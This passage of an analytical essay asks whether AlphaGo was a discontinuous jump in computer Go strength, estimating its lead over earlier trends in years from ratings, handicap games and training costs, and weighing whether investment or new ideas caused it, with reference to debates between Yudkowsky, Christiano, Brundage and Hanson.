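The versions that played Lee and Ke are harder to judge. Their rollouts might have revealed that a ring-shaped group was doomed when the value network misjudged it, but rollouts were also bad at this kind of fight. Thirteen formal games against individual professionals, none of whom could practise against the program beforehand, were far too few to show whether these versions had the weakness.

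## Was AlphaGo a break from the earlier trend?

AlphaGo was far stronger in ordinary games than any program before it. Brundage reports that Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". But Go programs had been improving for decades, so people could have expected some gain by October 2015 even without AlphaGo. The size of the jump depends on how much later a program of AlphaGo's strength would have appeared if the earlier trend had continued.

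### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, developed a way to measure this. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures it by how many years early the progress came:

size of jump = gain / yearly rate of earlier progress − years since the last data point

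Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the measure has jumped 95 years ahead of the earlier trend.

The project ignores jumps of ten years or less and calls those over a hundred years large. It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was regular enough that the new point clearly lies outside any plausible continuation. Of the 38 trends it checked, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, but the researchers had picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. Chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, although AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* calls a four-year jump in 2008 notable.

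The project's case studies don't include Go, but the calculation can be done with the ratings in DeepMind's 2016 paper. AlphaGo on one machine was rated 961 Elo points above Crazy Stone, and the distributed version that beat Fan was rated 1,211 points above it. At 230 points per dan, those leads are 4.2 and 5.3 dan. Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on KGS by 2014, so the last data point before AlphaGo was about a year old.

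| Version of AlphaGo | Lead in dan | Jump if programs gained one dan a year | Jump if they gained one dan in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 4.2 | 3.2 years | 11.5 years |
| Distributed | 5.3 | 4.3 years | 14.8 years |

At a pace of one dan a year, AlphaGo made four to five years' worth of progress and came three to four years early. This jump is about the size of the 2008 jump in chess and well below the project's ten-year threshold. The last column uses the slower pace of 2011 to 2014, when the best rank on KGS rose only from 5 to 6 dan. At that pace, AlphaGo came more than a decade early. The choice of rate matters much more than the choice between the two versions.

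### How fast had programs been improving?

Two years before AlphaGo beat Fan, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. In the Ing Cup's games against young players, programs gained a little under a stone a year. The KGS account Zen19 gained close to one dan a year from 2009. Grace, who later co-wrote AI Impacts' study, had only informed guesses for the 1980s, because programs seldom entered tournaments with people and so had no ratings.

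Progress was less steady than this average suggests, with long pauses and sudden rises. The Ing Cup record improved from 17 stones to 13 in a single year but did not improve over another three years, partly because the competition's rules lowered the handicap two stones at a time. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, is a better guide to the long run because it converts many games between people and programs to one scale. It puts Handtalk, the leading program of 1997, at about 6 kyu, and hand-coded programs stayed near that level until Monte Carlo tree search replaced them.

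Zen then climbed quickly. It reached 1 dan on KGS in 2009 and in August 2010 became the first program to hold 3 dan, according to the forum thread *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (2010). By June 2011 it held 5 dan, and in March 2012 it won 62% of 58 rated games at 6 dan, as a player reported in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*. That is nearly two dan a year, almost twice the rate Grace measured. But she followed a single account, while the higher ranks belonged to Zen19D, a version that ran on six linked computers. The games were also fast, and such programs typically played about a stone worse at slower time limits, according to *Computers reach 5d on KGS*.

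The rise stopped after March 2012. In a poll in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan steadily within two years. Almost four years passed before an experimental version of Zen even briefly reached that level.

The size of AlphaGo's jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends on how the pause is treated. If the pause is taken as the new trend, the yearly rate is close to zero and the jump can look arbitrarily large. If it is ignored, extending Zen's 6 dan of March 2012 at one dan a year predicts about 9.6 dan in October 2015. Adding AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone to Crazy Stone's 6 dan gives about 10.2 dan for the single-machine version and 11.3 for the distributed version, which puts them only about seven and 20 months ahead of the trend, respectively.

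The long-run rate of about one stone a year seems the most reasonable choice. The slow rate rests on a gain of a single rank, which is too little to establish a trend. Starting the line from March 2012 errs in the opposite direction, because it assumes that programs would make up the progress they had missed. The best program in 2015 was 6 dan or slightly weaker, and a forecast had to start from there. Progress had resumed after an earlier pause, so the history supported the long-run average better than a permanent halt.

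Even so, earlier progress had been so irregular that AI Impacts might well not call AlphaGo's jump robust. Monte Carlo tree search had also caused a rise well above the average. At Zen's pace from 2009 to 2012, AlphaGo's 4.2 dan gain would be a little over two years of progress.

### Checking against games with people

Elo ratings from games between programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so the jump may be smaller when measured by games against people. *Densei matches* records that the best programs of the UEC Cup played a 9-dan professional each spring, with 30 minutes a side and then 30 seconds a move. In the table, AlphaGo's match against Lee and Zen's three even games against Cho had longer time limits.

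| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap stones | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida | 4 | Won |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun | 4 | Won |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun | 3 | Lost |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 0 | Won 4–1 |
| March 2016 | Zen | Kobayashi Koichi | 3 | Won |
| November 2016 | Zen | Cho Chikun | 0 | Lost 1–2 |

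Programs needed a four-stone handicap against professionals in March 2015. At a gain of one stone a year, they would have played leading professionals on even terms in about March 2019. AlphaGo did so in March 2016, three years early. The estimate from the ratings agrees, though it is for an earlier, weaker version. Most of the professionals in the spring matches were veterans, so the gap to Lee was probably somewhat wider than four stones.

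Results against human professionals suggest that AlphaGo Fan was a smaller jump than DeepMind's ratings imply. The scale used by computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as an amateur 9 dan, a 2-dan professional as 6⅔ dan, and a four-stone handicap as worth three and a half stones. A program that breaks even with a 9-dan professional at four stones is therefore about 5½ dan. AlphaGo's 8–2 score against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, corresponds to a lead of about one dan, which puts it near 7⅔ dan. That is about two dan stronger than the programs of March 2015, whereas DeepMind's ratings imply a gain of four or five.

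The difference arises mainly because the two scales rank Fan differently. DeepMind's ratings put him more than four dan above Crazy Stone, while the conversion puts him little more than one dan above programs of that level. Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, had beaten Crazy Stone only 3–1, so a gap of more than four dan between Crazy Stone and a 2p looks too large. But the conversion is also crude, because it assumes that a stone means the same at every level and mixes ranks from different countries. Allowing for the seven months that had passed, a jump of two dan would put AlphaGo Fan only about a year and a half ahead of the trend.

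Zen's results show that the faster pace extended beyond DeepMind. Zen needed a three-stone handicap against Kobayashi in March 2016, but eight months later it won a game against Cho without a handicap. It reached 8 dan on KGS in June, according to *Zen gets 8 dan on KGS* (2016), although one of its accounts had by then started resigning games in which it would have to give five or more stones. Zen's developers had begun adding neural networks before DeepMind published its method, so they would probably have passed the old plateau without that method, though perhaps more slowly.

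### Equal hardware, and the time from beginner to champion

The trend can also be defined by improvements in software alone, not faster computers. Grace estimated that each doubling of computing power had added about 100 Elo points, though less as programs got stronger, and that hardware could account for about half of all progress. Better software alone would then have added about half a dan, or 115 Elo points, a year.

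With one GPU, AlphaGo was 252 points above Crazy Stone, which is equal to 2.2 years of software progress. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves a jump of about one year. With two GPUs, its lead was 809 points, or seven years of software progress, which leaves a jump of six years. Adjusting for hardware therefore does not necessarily shrink the jump, because it also lowers the trend that the jump is measured against. The one-GPU figure is less reliable, since a bottleneck may have held that version back.

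A third measure is how long programs took to cross the range of human skill. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and superhuman in 2017, a span of more than 30 years. She bases the 2017 date partly on AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over the version that beat Ke Jie. By the Elo formula, if that version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, AlphaGo Zero would win more than half of its games against him.

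AlphaGo hardly stands out on this measure. If it had arrived three or four years later, the 30-year climb would have been only about a tenth longer. But the measure was meant to show how long machines stay within the human range, not whether AlphaGo broke from the earlier trend, and AlphaGo could have skipped several years of progress at the top without changing the result much. The climb's starting date is also uncertain, and Grace notes that AI Impacts had not investigated early Go programs in depth.

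### Yudkowsky, Brundage and AI Impacts

On the day DeepMind announced the win over Fan, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, described the result as at least a decade ahead of the trend, citing the paper. But the decade that Silver and colleagues mentioned referred to people's expectations, not to the measured progress of programs. Measured progress gives a ten-year jump only if the trend is based on the slow rate of 2011 to 2014.

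He argues more generally, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that an earlier system can share 19 of a later system's 20 important ideas without having 95% of its ability. He says AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology yet "broke trends on Go performance". He grants that one could list many technical precursors, but says "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability".

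The KGS record partly contradicts this. In January 2016, before DeepMind's paper appeared, Facebook's darkfmcts3 held 5 dan and Zen briefly reached 7 dan, so programs with neural networks were already closing the lower part of the gap. But on DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo Fan was at least three dan above Zen's peak, and no other program had come near AlphaGo Fan. Yudkowsky's general point holds up better than his figure of a decade.

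Brundage accepted that AlphaGo might have been "a few years ahead of schedule" on reported strength, but he objected to the schedule because small teams had set it. Most earlier programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups, as Grace's 2013 survey also found, while he estimated DeepMind's team at 15 to 20 people. DeepMind also had far more hardware and a large collection of KGS games. He argued that anyone should have expected such an effort to beat the earlier trend, and he did not think it obvious that AlphaGo departed from a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware.

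Brundage proposed keeping separate records for small and large efforts, which would make forecasts more useful. But nobody had made an effort on DeepMind's scale at Go before, so the record for large efforts would have had no earlier points to draw a trend from. His doubt therefore can't be tested directly. It would also explain the unadjusted jump without changing its size.

AI Impacts has not taken a position on AlphaGo's jump. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which asks whether machines with general human-level ability might appear suddenly, mentions only the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system. AI Impacts had not investigated that claim. It also wrote that a single such case among many areas of recent progress would be weak evidence about the rest, and that a jump matters only if people had been working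 to improve the measure in question. Strength at Go easily meets that condition, since programmers had competed to improve it for decades.

The method also involves a lot of judgement. The same page puts the chess jump at a little over five years and dates it to 2007, whereas the project's study of chess gives four years and 2008, even though both used the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings. Since two readings of a long and fairly regular chess series differ by about a year, an uncertainty of several years for Go is not surprising.

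### Was progress smooth inside DeepMind?

The public saw AlphaGo only when it won matches, so steady improvement inside DeepMind would have looked like a sudden leap. David Silver said the project began around 2014. The 2016 paper gives no dated ratings for versions before October 2015, but other results allow a rough estimate of their strength.

In December 2014, the network that Maddison and colleagues had trained won 11% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts, which puts it about 360 Elo points behind. Adding a search to the network gained about 330 points. The combined program was therefore about as strong as Pachi, which held 2 dan on KGS. If the distributed AlphaGo of October 2015 was about 11 dan, DeepMind's programs gained some nine dan in ten months. DeepMind's own ratings cover the next two periods:

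| Period | Gain in dan | Length | Dan per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 to October 2015 | about 9 | 10 months | about 11 |
| October 2015 to March 2016 (Fan to Lee) | 2.6 | 5 months | about 6 |
| March to December 2016 (Lee to Master) | 4.9 | 10 months | about 6 |

The first row is the least reliable, because it chains together several results between programs and mixes KGS ranks with Elo ratings. The dan figures are probably also too high near the top, where a stone is worth more than 230 points. But even if the true rates were half as large, DeepMind's programs would still have improved several times as fast as the field had, and done so over two years rather than in one burst.

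This looks more like a change of pace than a single jump. AI Impacts found jumps and changes of pace together in several other trends. For example, the British aircraft Fairey Delta 2 set an air speed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the yearly growth in the record then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. In Go, the distance from the old trend also kept growing. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on AlphaZero, puts AlphaGo Zero's rating at 5,185, more than 1,500 points above that of the best people. It was also 3,256 points above Crazy Stone's, or about 14 dan at 230 points each. The old trend of one dan a year would have added only three dan between 2014 and October 2017, so DeepMind was about 11 years ahead. At Labelle's rough 302 points per stone for professionals, it was about eight years ahead. These ratings come mostly from games between related programs,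 so both figures are probably too high.

DeepMind's month-to-month progress could still have included sudden jumps. Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo Fan's rating by 474 points, and removing the policy network lowered it by 813. If the team had added each network in one step, the program would have gained about two dan from the value network and three and a half from the policy network. But the networks improved gradually during training, so the team probably tested weaker versions of both along the way. The size of the jumps also depends on two questions raised on Issawiki: how many designs DeepMind tried before it found this one, and how good the second-best was. If the second-best design was almost as strong, the final choice was a small step, but if most attempts failed badly, a single success could have produced a large one. DeepMind's papers don't answer either question.

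### The choice of curve

People who doubt that AlphaGo was a discontinuity sometimes argue that its rating would have formed a continuous curve on a graph kept inside DeepMind. The usual objection is that one can draw a nearly straight line through almost any event afterwards by choosing the right measure, group and range of years. A graph covering one laboratory over four years, out of about half a century of computer Go, is one such choice.

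A program first beat a strong professional with a nine-stone handicap in August 2008, with four stones in March 2012 and with none in March 2016. The handicap fell by 1.4 stones a year in the first period and by one a year in the second, so by these three points AlphaGo arrived on schedule or slightly late. Progress looks steady only because these points leave out the three years after March 2012, when the handicap did not fall.

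Whether progress was continuous depends on the time scale. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to beating AlphaGo Lee in three days of training. Its rating rose smoothly on a graph marked in hours, but the same run would look almost vertical on a graph marked in years.

Anyone who wants a large jump can also get one by starting the trend in 2011, measuring only games between programs and crediting AlphaGo with its biggest cluster. The best protection against choices in either direction is to use a trend described before the event. Grace published her rate of one stone a year in 2013, before AlphaGo, and she measured what programmers were trying to improve. That is the strongest reason to prefer the estimate of three to four years over both the decade and the straight line, although the games against people suggest that this estimate may be somewhat high for AlphaGo Fan.

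Even if AlphaGo improved smoothly inside DeepMind, that would have been of little use to outsiders. Rival programmers, professionals and forecasters could extrapolate only from the public record, in which the best program of September 2015 still needed a handicap of about four stones against a top professional.

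## Did money and computing power or new ideas cause the jump?

DeepMind's programs were three or four years ahead of the old trend in October 2015 and perhaps eight to eleven years ahead two years later. One explanation is investment. Individuals and small groups had built nearly all the earlier programs, so a company that put 15 to 20 researchers and a lot of hardware on Go could expect to move faster. The other explanation is that a few new ideas did the work, above all a value network for the full board and, in later versions, self-play training in which the search acted as the teacher. The two explanations predict different results in several comparisons:

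| Comparison | If investment was the cause | If ideas were the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Far more hardware for a program of the old kind | Large gain | Small gain |
| A program with many GPUs but no value network | Close to AlphaGo | Well behind AlphaGo |
| A newer AlphaGo on a fraction of the old hardware | Weaker play | Possibly stronger play |
| Small teams that know the published method | Far behind | Quick to catch up |
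| The same method in chess, where many people had already worked hard | Small gain | Large gain |

Most of these comparisons change more than one thing at a time, so their results need some care.

### What DeepMind spent

Brundage compares DeepMind's 15 to 20 people with the one or two on Facebook's program, darkforest. Silver dated the start of DeepMind's project to around 2014. If 20 people had worked on it full time from January 2014, DeepMind would have put in 35 person-years by the match against Fan Hui. The true figure is probably much lower, since teams rarely start at full size. Tian and Zhu could have put in at most a little over one person-year on darkforest between May 2015 and January 2016.

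DeepMind probably stood out less for the total hours its researchers spent than for concentrating them on one program. Coulom had been working on Crazy Stone for eight years by 2014, and dozens of other people had written Go programs. Nobody has added up their hours, but over a decade they may well have exceeded DeepMind's. They mostly built separate programs, however, and each had to repeat much of the others' work. Some of DeepMind's researchers also knew the field unusually well, and Brundage points out that the search for new methods drew on the Go expertise of Silver and Huang. After the match in London, DeepMind hired Fan Hui as well.

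The computing bill for the first version was surprisingly small. DeepMind's published training times for AlphaGo Fan's networks add up as follows:

| Stage | GPUs | Time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating strong players | 50 | 3 weeks | 1,050 |
| Improving through self-play | 50 | 1 day | 50 |
| Training the value network | 50 | 1 week | 350 |

Generating the 30 million games for the value network would have added about 330 GPU-days, assuming 200 moves a game and the 4.8 milliseconds per position that DeepMind reported, bringing the total to roughly 1,800 GPU-days. A university group with ten GPUs could have done all of this in six months.

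That is only the cost of the final training, and DeepMind did not publish what its discarded versions cost. Fifty GPUs also let a team train a value network in a week, so it can try several designs before a team with five GPUs gets its first result. Even so, 15 to 20 researchers must have cost far more than five GPU-years, so most of the money behind the October 2015 result probably went on people.

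DeepMind never said how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's training games, so *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, from March 2018, estimates the number. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. At 211 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, one machine would have needed 414 million seconds to play them. Finishing in three days would take 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs at four per machine. At Google's rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, that would cost $2,986,822.

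The seven digits overstate the figure's precision. Google owned the chips and did not pay its own retail price, and DeepMind may have used an older type than the one Google rented out. The program also resigned many games early, which saved moves. But the sum leaves out the processors that adjusted the network's weights, all earlier experiments and all salaries. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates the cost of final training runs from their computation and the price of GPUs, and warns that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller.

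The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for the 40-day run. It produced 5.9 times as many games with a network twice as deep, so if each evaluation took twice as long, it would have cost about $35 million. The GPU-based rows in this table assume a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour:

| Program | Computation | Rough cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5 GPU-years | $130,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 6,380 TPUs | $3 million |
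| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | about 12 times the 3-day run | $35 million |
| ELF OpenGo | 74 GPU-years | $1.9 million |
| KataGo, June 2019 | 1.4 GPU-years | $37,000 |

AlphaGo Fan trained on older, slower GPUs than the last two programs, so its row is not strictly comparable with theirs. The order of magnitude still matters in judging whether investment caused the jump. A Google-sized computing budget can explain AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Fan, the first program to beat a professional, did not need one for its final training.

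### Hardware without the new ideas

More hardware would not have taken the old programs to professional strength. Extra simulations improved their play less and less, and at the last measured rate of improvement, matching a top professional would have taken at least 6,000 times as much computation. If a rich company had only bought more computers for Crazy Stone or Zen, the program would probably have become slightly stronger but stayed at amateur level.

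Facebook's darkforest had a policy network, tree search and plenty of GPUs, but no value network. It reached 5 dan on KGS, far below AlphaGo. Crazy Stone held 6 dan on KGS and had a rating of 1,929 on DeepMind's scale, so a 5-dan program would be at about 1,700. AlphaGo on one machine was at 2,890, about 1,190 points higher. It lost 474 points when DeepMind removed its value network, so the value network accounts for roughly 40% of the gap between the two programs, and comparing them doesn't isolate its effect.

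The other 700 points must have come from elsewhere. According to Brundage, the largest version of Facebook's program, Darkforest, ran on 64 GPUs but only eight CPUs, whereas AlphaGo's single machine had 48 CPUs, which let it run far more rollouts. Darkforest's search also considered only three to five moves in each position. A larger team would probably have found and fixed these weaknesses. Tian and Zhu described several obvious ways to improve their program.

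Darkforest is good evidence that GPUs during play were not enough. Facebook was short of both ideas and people, so the program's results don't show which shortage held darkforest back. Its progress gives the investment explanation some support, since Brundage notes that it had gained two or three dan in a few months with a tiny team.

### Search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 with a twelfth as many TPUs, so more hardware during play cannot explain the gains after March 2016. But its training used far more computation than AlphaGo Fan's, about 300 times as much for the three-day run and 3,000 times as much for the 40-day run. The 100–0 score therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computation.

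DeepMind's test of four network designs partly separates the effect of ideas from that of money and computing power. With the same training games and the same search, the residual design and the merging of the two networks each added about 600 Elo points. Money spent on Go cannot account for much of that gain, since residual networks came from published research on image recognition. However, the training games were expensive to produce.

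Using search as the teacher also depended on computing power. Searching at every move made each of AlphaGo Zero's training games much more useful for learning than AlphaGo Fan's, but it also took much more computation. A single programmer could do little with the idea in October 2017, because even a machine with four TPUs would have needed about 13 years to play the games of the three-day run. Before DeepMind had the idea, it had no comparably good way to turn thousands of chips into playing strength. Neither the idea nor the computing power would have produced much alone, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the result each one accounts for.

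However, Wu cut the computation the method needed to about a fiftieth of what ELF OpenGo used, with techniques that mostly came from one person. After 2017, new ideas could replace much of the computation, which is hard to explain if only spending mattered.

### What quick copying proves

Other groups caught up with each published version of AlphaGo within about a year. Zen is the most informative case, because its developers already had a strong program and were adding neural networks to it when DeepMind published the value network. Within ten months, Zen was playing even games against Cho Chikun.

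In October 2017 others could not yet copy AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) gave two possible reasons: Google had TPUs that nobody else could get, or DeepMind alone had the expertise to make existing ideas work together. Neither barrier lasted long. A few pages of description had spread most of the expertise, and Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on ordinary GPUs and released it within seven months. Leela Zero ran on volunteers' GPUs.

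This only partly supports the ideas explanation, because copying a method costs much less than finding it. Someone who copies already knows that the method works and can skip the designs that failed. DeepMind's first attempt at a value network failed because it memorised game results. The fix, taking only one position from each game, looks simple now that it has been published. The number of other designs DeepMind tried and dropped is unknown. If there were many, the investment paid mainly for the search for ideas, and both explanations are true at different stages.

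Tencent's Fine Art is evidence that investment helped cause the jump. Once AlphaGo's basic design was public, another well-funded company could apparently find many of AlphaGo Lee's improvements by itself.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

The fullest argument about why Go jumped was a long written conversation in September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve gradually. Christiano argued that investment explained the jump. He said programmers could make so much progress because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". He thought jumps like AlphaGo's happen when the source of a field's best result shifts from an individual programmer to a large laboratory.

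He began by putting AlphaGo roughly on schedule. Programs had gained about a stone a year since 1980 and stood at 4 or 5 dan in 2012. AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger about four years later, and he attributed one of those stones to its larger hardware. The later versions were harder to fit in. He first estimated that they were five or six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky objected to measuring in stones, and Christiano then worked in Elo points:

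- The strongest AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012.
- At an earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress.
- Only five years had passed, so the program was 11 years early.
- Hardware during play accounted for at least two of those years, and ratings from self-play exaggerate.

This brought him to seven to nine years. He then settled on an overall best guess of ten, which he called a lot bigger than five. So the chief defender of the investment explanation accepted a jump about as large as its critics claimed, but the two men still disagreed about what it meant.

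They also agreed on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky said that nobody else had a "medium-sized team of 15 people with corporate TPU backing" trying to build such a system, while several small outfits were writing game programs for the prestige. Christiano described the situation in almost the same way, apart from the TPUs, since the version that beat Fan Hui ran its networks on GPUs. Yudkowsky argued that important advances often come from places where few people are investing, so a forecaster who waits for heavy investment will miss them. Christiano replied that he finds jumps in neglected fields unsurprising, and that they become rarer as more people and money arrive.

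Yudkowsky's best objection was that it is easy to tell a story afterwards in which AlphaGo was predictable. He did not recall people in the field announcing a year earlier that they were about to beat the professionals. Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The adjustment for DeepMind's effort, however, came after AlphaGo. Christiano said that a forecast would have needed a formula for how progress depends on spending, and that most reasonable formulas would have been roughly right. He also said he did not know in much detail what had happened inside DeepMind.

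His claim about formulas can be roughly checked. Suppose that DeepMind's team was ten times as large as a typical earlier one, which had gained about one dan a year. DeepMind should then have gained ten dan a year if progress rises in proportion to the number of people, or about three if it rises with the square root. DeepMind's own ratings imply about six dan a year after October 2015, and a rougher estimate for the ten months before that gives a rate of 11. The choice of formula therefore matters a good deal, and only the proportional one fits the early months. Large teams usually get less from each additional person, which suggests that headcount alone does not explain DeepMind's speed and that computation or ideas must have contributed.

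### Chess as a comparison

Christiano also asked what the graph for chess looked like, and whether neural networks that evaluate positions had caused a noticeable jump there. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander lists chess engines among Christiano's favourite examples and AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's. Alexander agrees with Yudkowsky that AlphaGo was a discontinuous improvement.

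Chess is a useful comparison because far more people had worked on chess programs than on Go programs, over decades, and DeepMind applied the same method to both games. Yudkowsky guessed that a graph of chess progress would show a jump for DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. Christiano posted a yearly list of ratings but acknowledged that it stopped too early to show the full effect of neural networks. AI Impacts found no jump in chess up to 2018 equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. In DeepMind's main match against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. That is a lead of about 50 Elo points, whereas AlphaGo on one machine had led the best other Go program by 961.

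The same ideas gained much less in chess, where many people had already found the easy improvements, and this fits the investment explanation. Part of the difference has other causes. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which compresses the ratings, and Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind was aiming for a general method rather than the strongest possible chess program. A rival explanation is that the games themselves differ. A chess program can estimate fairly well who is ahead by counting pieces, but a Go program had no such shortcut, so a network that learned to judge positions helped much more in Go, regardless of how many people had worked on either game.

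### Hanson's reply to AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's 2017 post argued against the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the speed of AI progress in 2008. Hanson had doubted that a system's overall design, or architecture, mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against this. It had become stronger after discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, its design was simpler than before, and one laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else. He wrote that Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond professionals in two years because "that's what happens when you improve and simplify the architecture".

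As an account of Go, this leaves out computation, which grew by a factor of hundreds or thousands in the same two years. It also overstates how far behind the old programs were, since they had been beating professionals with four handicap stones since 2012. His observation about human knowledge is sounder. In March 2016, Brundage had listed the KGS game records among the inputs that might explain AlphaGo's strength, and said nobody could tell how much they mattered until DeepMind tried training without them. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program with enough computation didn't need them.

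Hanson did not dispute any of this for Go. He classed AlphaGo Zero with simple, general tools such as list-sorting methods and linear regression, which have long outperformed people at particular tasks, and he agreed that architecture can matter a lot for such tools. He disagreed about systems with a range as wide as the whole economy. He expects those to need complicated combinations of many tools, so he sees the discovery of one more tool as weak evidence about them. His reply is therefore compatible with the view that new ideas caused the improvement in Go programs.

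### DeepMind's own account

DeepMind's researchers have mostly credited their methods. The 2016 paper presented the policy and value networks, and the way the search combined them, as its contribution. When the team announced AlphaGo Zero, Silver said it showed that algorithms matter much more than computing power or the amount of data. Silver and Hassabis's announcement was a little more even-handed, attributing AlphaGo's falling power consumption to better hardware and, more recently, better algorithms.

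Silver's claim holds for the hardware a program needs during a match. It is much weaker for training, where AlphaGo Zero used more computation than almost any earlier AI system and did without human data by generating millions of its own games. Researchers also have an interest in crediting their ideas rather than their employer's chips. But the team, unlike outsiders, was in a position to know which of its attempts had failed on the same hardware.

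Issawiki points to a proposed experiment that would separate the causes better than any of these arguments. Researchers or students would get modern hardware but only the knowledge of neural networks that people had in the 1970s or 1980s, to see how close they could come to current results. For Go, the equivalent would be a team with DeepMind's budget but none of its ideas, which is hard to arrange now that textbooks cover them. A simpler and feasible test would be to train AlphaGo Fan's self-play stage with AlphaGo Zero's computation, and AlphaGo Zero's loop with only AlphaGo Fan's, then have the two programs play each other. DeepMind did not publish such a test.
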